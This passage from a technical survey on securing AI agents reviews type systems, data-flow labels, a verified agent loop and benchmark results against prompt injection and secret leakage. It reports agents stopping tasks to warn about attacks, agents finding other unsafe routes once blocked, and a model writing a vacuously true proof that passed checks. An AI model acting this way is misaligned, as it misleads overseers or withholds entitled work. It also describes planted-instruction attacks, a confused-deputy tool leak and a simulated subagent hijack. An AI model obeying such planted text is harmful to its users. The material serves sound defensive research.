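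An operating system's sandbox covers this case better, because it confines a process and the programs it starts, whatever language they are in. But its rules are usually coarser, such as limiting access to a fixed set of folders, and it can't distinguish a trusted bibliography entry from an invented one. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the two approaches as complementary. Sandboxes have bugs too. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, point to Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that could give a program extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

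### Java's security record

In 2003, Leroy reported that most known attacks by applets exploited library bugs "in a type-safe way". The attacking code could pass a correct verifier because it called library methods with arguments of the right types, but the methods then did something they shouldn't have.

Holzinger and colleagues later studied the question in detail. They collected 87 exploits, programs that attack a known flaw, mostly for Oracle's version of Java. After removing those that didn't work and merging duplicates, they had 61. Of these, 56 escaped the sandbox completely, three revealed information and two disrupted the computer's normal operation. The researchers found nine recurring weaknesses, and many exploits used more than one:

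| Weakness | What it involves | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted classes | use of internal library classes that are off limits to applets | 32 |
| Class loading | access to classes that the program shouldn't be able to load | 31 |
| Privileged classes | new classes that receive full permissions | 31 |
| Reflection | access to hidden methods and fields by name | 28 |
| Confused deputies | trusted code that acts on behalf of an untrusted caller | 22 |
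| Caller sensitivity | methods that behave differently depending on who calls them | 22 |
| Method handles | a newer alternative to reflection | 21 |
| Serialization and type confusion | flaws in restoring saved objects, or in keeping track of types | 9 |
| Privileged execution | code that passes every permission check | 7 |

Only four of the 61 exploits involved type confusion, the kind of error the verifier is meant to prevent. Other parts of the virtual machine can also cause type confusion. The exact shares may not be representative, because 52 of the original 87 exploits came from a single security research company. Still, the pattern is consistent with Leroy's earlier observation.

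Many of the weaknesses were in the library's design, not just its code. Holzinger and colleagues estimate that changing or replacing a few caller-sensitive methods would have stopped 22 of the exploits. Java's maintainers often fixed a particular flaw but left its cause in place, so attackers could use a similar flaw instead. The number of library packages that applets were forbidden to use also grew, from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 version of Java 8.

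Coker, Maass and colleagues (2015) found in *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* that applications used little of the flexibility the sandbox offered. Much of its complexity served little purpose for ordinary programs, but attackers could still look for flaws in the parts those programs didn't need.

An agent calls tools much as an applet called library methods. Suppose Michelle's assistant has a tool called `search_documents` that runs under an administrator's account and doesn't check who is asking. A plan could call it with a valid search term and receive her colleagues' salary records. The tool is a confused deputy, but a type check will accept the call because it is well typed. A data-flow check will also accept the plan if the tool's description labels the results as something Michelle may read.

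Agent developers have some advantages. TACIT's shared interface is far smaller than Java's library, and a developer can leave out any tool an agent doesn't need. But a small interface may depend on a large email or banking system, whose bugs also matter. Each new tool also adds code that must reject improper requests without help from the checker.

### The end of the Security Manager

Java's maintainers eventually abandoned the permission half of the sandbox. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley give three reasons for disabling the Security Manager in JDK 24: it had long since stopped being the main protection for Java programs on users' computers, it was rarely used on servers, and it took a lot of work to maintain. According to OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 486*, applications can no longer turn the Security Manager on, either at startup or while running. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently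 Disabled* adds that the system's permissions file is gone and that a later release will remove the rest of the programming interface.

Java still uses bytecode verification, and strict field initialization will soon extend it. One likely reason it has outlasted the Security Manager is that it requires almost no work from anyone. Compilers produce the types the verifier needs, and the same rules suit every program. The Security Manager needed a list of permissions for each application and a check in every library method that did something sensitive. Its maintainers had to keep all of this working for the few people who used it.

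Java still has its verifier, but verified code needs other protection to run safely. A Java program that passes verification today can open any file its user's account can open, unless the operating system or a container prevents it.

An agent's tool contracts, data labels and lists of permitted recipients resemble the Security Manager's permissions much more than the verifier's types, because someone has to write them for each company and revise them whenever a tool or a job changes. If that becomes too much trouble, developers may grant every permission, as many Java developers did.

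### Verifying the agent framework

The trusted code also includes the framework, the program that carries out each action a model requests. Garby and colleagues verified an interpreter for their own small language. Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow, an existing framework small enough to verify, and wrote a version of its main loop in Dafny.

Their proof makes no assumptions about the language model. In Dafny, the model is a method with no body, so the prover has to allow for every action it could possibly return. The loop must then obey three rules:

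- It reads files only inside the agent's workspace.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops taking steps once it reaches a fixed limit.

The last rule sets a limit on calls, as Soteria does, but adds a proof that the loop respects the limit. None of the three rules limits spending.

Moon and Varshney express such rules as a condition on a single step, Π(s, a, e, s′). Here s is the framework's state before the step, a is the action that the model requests, e is the resulting effect on the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the framework refuses an action, e is "no effect". They first prove that a simplified version of the loop always satisfies the condition, then connect it to the detailed version in three parts:

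1. Both versions start in matching states.
2. Whenever the detailed version takes a step, the simplified one can take a step for the same action, with a matching effect, and end in a matching state.
3. If the simplified step obeys the condition, so does the detailed one.

The two versions therefore stay matched through a run of any length, and every step of the detailed version complies with the rules. This holds however capable the model is, because the proof covers every action it could request.

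Language models wrote most of the formal material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. Four runs on two small agent programs each used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Moon and Varshney normally hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety rules, so that the specification wouldn't merely describe what the code already did.

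They also tried the process without hiding the code, and one of the resulting proofs was valid but worthless. The second program didn't fit the template for the rules, so the model left one of the template's records empty. A rule that every entry in that record must be permitted was then true because there were no entries. Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed three further tests meant to catch weak specifications.

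The guarantee holds only if the agent can affect the outside world solely through the verified loop. The proof does not cover tools that call Python directly, bugs in the operating system, or what an approved tool does once the loop has called it. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if the framework offers a general shell command, the guarantee is no stronger than the restrictions on that command.

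Java researchers reached a similar point once they had proofs about the verifier, and Leroy suggested the library as a promising next target for formal methods. For agents, the equivalent would be to prove properties of the tools' code. A proof about `send_email` could show that it sends each message only to the address it was given, but not what the receiving mail server does with the message.

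## Measured protection and loss of usefulness

Researchers have tested TACIT, ELBA, CaMeL, SPA, Soteria and LACUNA in simulated settings such as offices, banks and shops, and have also tested TACIT on real software problems. Nearly all the attacks in these tests failed. The effect on ordinary work varied much more, from a clear gain to the loss of almost half the tasks an agent could otherwise finish.

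### The benchmarks

Most of the security results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: banking, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, and travel booking. In the security tests, some of the data that the agent's tools return contains an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

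In tau2-bench, the agent works in customer service, for example at an airline or a shop. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to solve the customer's problem within the company's rules. SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software problems from GitHub, and the agent has to write a code change that fixes each one.

### Leaked secrets and invented references

Odersky and colleagues also built their own test, which looks only for leaked secrets. The agent works on a small software project with a folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. In 120 trials, which combine 12 ordinary tasks with 10 attacks, a file tells the agent to reveal the secrets. In another 11, the user asks for them directly or poses as somebody entitled to them, such as an administrator in an emergency. Two models went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets as plain text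 and once in TACIT's `Classified` wrapper. The table gives the number of leaks:

| Trials | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain text | MiniMax M2.5, plain text | Either model, `Classified` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 with planted instructions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 11 with a malicious request | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Share of all trials without a leak | 98.5% | 91.6% | 100% |

Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted instruction without help, so the wrapper made a difference for that model in only two trials. The zeros in the last column follow from TACIT's design, because the agent's model never receives the contents of a `Classified` value. The trials mainly confirm that the compiler and library work as intended.

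The wrapper did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks the models completed. Sonnet 4.6 completed 83.3% without it and 99.2% with it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 88.3% without it and 90.0% with it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's large gain comes from their setup. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack instead of finishing the task.

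Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA's bibliography rule, which the compiler also enforces, on 100 computer science topics. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The ELBA agent, which could only add entries fetched from DBLP, made no such mistakes in 925 citations. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 5. The ordinary agent was also more expensive to run in this test because it needed about four times as many calls to the model.

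### Planted instructions

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on all four AgentDojo settings, with the same two models that CaMeL's developers had used. Zhao and colleagues later did the same with LACUNA. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in each setting and the number of successful attacks, out of about 950 in each row. CaMeL's figures come from its developers' 2025 results.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
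|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 63.6 | 7 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| o4-mini | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |
| o4-mini | LACUNA | 66.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 1 |

In the one successful attack on TACIT, the user asked the agent to book hotel A, and the attacker had added a recommendation for hotel B to hotel A's reviews. The agent booked hotel A but also quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because hotel B's name appeared in the answer. Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, since their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. But the attacker's advertisement still reached the user, much as hidden text in a phishing email can reach someone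 reading a summary of the email.

Zhao and colleagues explain that some attacks on LACUNA can succeed because an attacker may get the model to misuse a capability that the developer granted for the task.

With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81.4% of the workspace tasks and TACIT only 52.9%. With Gemini on the travel tasks, CaMeL almost always failed and TACIT completed 64.3%. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task scores as comparable to CaMeL's, but with such large gaps in both directions, the scores don't show which design is more useful. The comparison also lacks an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without these systems.

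### When an attack gets past the model

Zhou and colleagues tested newer models and used only the Slack setting, which pairs 21 user tasks with 5 attacker goals, giving 105 combinations. They worded the attacks in three ways and tried them on Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Every attack failed, even with ELBA's data-flow policy switched off.

This result is good news about the models, but it doesn't measure the policy's protection, because the policy had no attacks left to stop. It also covers only attacks whose wording has been public for years. Zhou and colleagues point out that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past the defenses of GPT-5.5, a newer model than the GPT-5.4 they tested.

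They therefore simulated attacks that do get past the model. In ELBA, subagents read all outside data. Normally a subagent receives its task together with the data. In the simulation, if the data contained the attack's marker, "TODO:", the subagent received only the data, so the attacker's text became its whole assignment. Zhou and colleagues ran the 105 combinations seven times, which gives 735 attempts per model:

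| Model | Attacks stopped, no policy | Attacks stopped, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without the policy, and none succeeded with it, whichever model was running. AgentDojo recorded 29 successes among the 2,940 runs with the policy, but in each case the agent had only opened a harmless web address. The simulation shows that the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it can't measure how often a real attacker would take over a subagent.

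Each model also completed between a third and 44% fewer tasks with the policy. The loss was similar when nobody was attacking. Of the 21 tasks, the models completed 14 to 18 without the policy and 8 to 10 with it. A user would therefore have a less useful agent every day, but benefit from the policy only on the rare day when an attack fooled the model.

### Strict labels and unfinished work

Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same Slack tasks with the same models. The table gives the range across the four models, and for the runs with attacks also across the three wordings:

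| System | Tasks completed, no attack (of 21) | Tasks completed under attack (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA, no policy | 14–18 | 78–93 |
| CaMeL, no policy | 13–17 | 55–84 |
| ELBA, with policy | 8–10 | 40–52 |
| CaMeL, with policy | 4–6 | 22–30 |

When both systems enforced their policies, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Twenty-one tasks are too few to be sure of this advantage in the runs without attacks. For one model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −7.4 to 34.1 percentage points. In the runs with attacks, ELBA had a clear advantage with all four models. Zhou and colleagues attribute ELBA's advantage to the fact that its agents can read some data before deciding what to do next, while CaMeL's plans are fixed. ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because working this way requires extra model calls.

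Girrens and Wang measured more directly how much usefulness is lost to labels by running SPA with and without its label check. The planning model was the small GPT-5.4-nano, and the attacks named the exact tools the agent would have to call. They used the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and a version that spreads each task over two to five requests, so that an attacker's data could stay in storage and do harm later.

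| Tasks | Label check | Completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Writing the plan before reading any data already left very few ways for an attack to succeed. On the single-request tasks, the label check stopped only four more of the 949 attacks, all four in banking, but the share of tasks completed fell by 24 percentage points. On the tasks with several requests, two of the successes recorded with the check on were scoring errors, because SPA had rejected both plans before they could run.

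The attacks were a weak test of the check, so these figures may understate how much protection it gives in return for the lost usefulness. A label check is most useful against a false value in an otherwise correct plan, such as the attacker's account number on a genuine-looking invoice. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks in AgentDojo mostly try to give the agent new instructions, and that they hardly test whether stored data can do harm later.

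### Customer service and programming

Many developers would expect a model to do worse when it has to write typed Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls. On tau2-bench, Odersky and colleagues found small gains instead:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
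| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The gains range from 0.8 to 3.7 points, averaged over ten runs of each task. Odersky and colleagues credit the tools' typed results and the compiler's error messages, both of which give the model clearer information. On SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5 went from 130 solved problems (43.3%) to 125 (41.7%), a drop that could be due to chance.

LACUNA also has models write Scala, but it did worse than tool calls. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 76.0% of 392 tau2-bench tasks, while the benchmark's standard agent solved 90.0%. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it solved 29.1%, compared with 33.2%. The 14-point gap with DeepSeek amounts to about 55 more unsolved tasks, though Zhao and colleagues call the result "on par". They switched off the models' reasoning for these runs, which may have hurt LACUNA because it depends on models writing correct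 code.

He and colleagues used a stricter score for Soteria. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking any of the formal rules. They tested four models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from tau2-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs such as editing files and documents. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four:

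| Tasks | No safeguard: completed | No safeguard: completed within the rules | Best of three other safeguards: within the rules | Soteria: within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules with any model, and in customer service it completed more tasks than an agent that was free to break them. Much of the retail gain came from having a plan at all. Without one, Opus 4.6 looked up everything it needed but then passed the customer to a human in 23 tasks.

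In the airline test that added Soteria's parts one at a time, proving the plan correct did little for these scores either. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's success from 44% to 46% and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 32%. Adding the monitor at the end raised GPT-5.4-mini's success from 50% to 60% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 38% to 62%. In the five runs with fewer planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8%, close to the 48.0% of AgentSpec, a monitor that uses no plan, and the difference could be chance. However, AgentSpec still broke between four and five rules per run on average.

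Agents may still fail to complete tasks safely when a system only blocks unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an earlier study, on the predecessor of tau2-bench, in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and notes that the finding rests on a single study. Agents using Soteria avoided such low completion rates, possibly because it shows a blocked agent which steps are still permitted.

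### Three kinds of cost

A checker can cause an agent to fail a task in several ways, which have different remedies. The agent's language may be unable to express what the task requires, the checker may refuse a harmless program, or the model may need so many attempts to satisfy the checker that it runs out of time or money.

Limits of the language probably explain some of CaMeL's low scores on Slack, where many tasks require the agent to read a message before it can know what to do. These limits had a larger effect in an optional mode of SPA that protects against misleading tool descriptions. In this mode, the planning model never sees the real tools. It invents the tools it needs, and SPA tries to match them to real ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, and the agent completed only 14.1% of tasks even with the label check off. Odersky and colleagues suspect a milder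 problem of this kind on SWE-bench Lite, because programming relies on shell commands that are awkward to write through TACIT's interface.

False rejections are harder to count. With labels on, SPA refused about 53% of runs, but many of those plans did break its rule. For example, the plan to pay a genuine Acme invoice broke the rule, which is stricter than the user would want, and a more precise checker would reject that plan too. Separating such cases from false rejections would require checking the refused plans by hand, which Girrens and Wang do not report doing.

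Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much useful work the check stopped. The check reduced the share of runs that reached execution from 81% to 37%, a drop of 44 points, while the share of tasks completed fell by 24 points. So a little over half of the plans it stopped would probably have done what the user asked.

When a system returns the checker's error to the model, a false rejection may cost only another attempt. This is usually cheap:

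| System | How often the model had to try again |
|---|---|
| TACIT, customer service | 0.32% to 7.93% of programs, with 1.06 to 1.39 retries each on average |
| ELBA, Slack | 0.13 retries per run, or 3.4% of the running time |
| LACUNA, research questions | 8.6% of programs rejected |
| LACUNA, retail | 22.4% of programs rejected, with about seven retries per task |
| Soteria, airline | about half of plans accepted at the first attempt, 95.6% within eight retries |

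The LACUNA figures are for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse on the telecom tasks, where the compiler rejected 89% of its programs and most turns made no progress. In ELBA, the model ran out of attempts in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

Soteria costs more in conversations because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. The average airline task with Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without safeguards. On Toolathlon, where one plan covers the whole job, the cost fell from $0.97 without safeguards to $0.43 with Soteria. Part of this saving may come from agents giving up sooner, since agents with Soteria completed fewer of these tasks than agents without safeguards.

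### What the tests leave out

The tests used small sets of tools that were known in advance. Soteria's airline rules, for instance, cover 15 tools, each described before the test. A company's agent might have hundreds of tools from many suppliers, some with poor descriptions, and the tests show little about how much harder it would be to write rules for them.

The researchers also wrote the policies for their own tests and could see the tasks as they wrote. He and colleagues corrected some of Soteria's rules and added missing ones while reviewing the results. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but the count of zero violations therefore applies to rules adjusted to these tasks. A fairer test would have one team write the policy and another choose the tasks and attacks.

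Few of the tasks were long. Toolathlon comes closest to testing long tasks, but He and colleagues used only 43 of its 108 tasks and stopped each after 100 steps, and no model completed a fifth of them with Soteria. Only the SWE-bench Lite comparison covered programming, where agents now do some of their longest work, and it used a single model. Many of the other models were small or a generation behind the best, and stronger ones might write acceptable programs more often.

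In all these experiments, the agents acted through functions with declared arguments. None had to click on a screen, so the results provide no evidence about agents that act mainly by clicking at screen coordinates.
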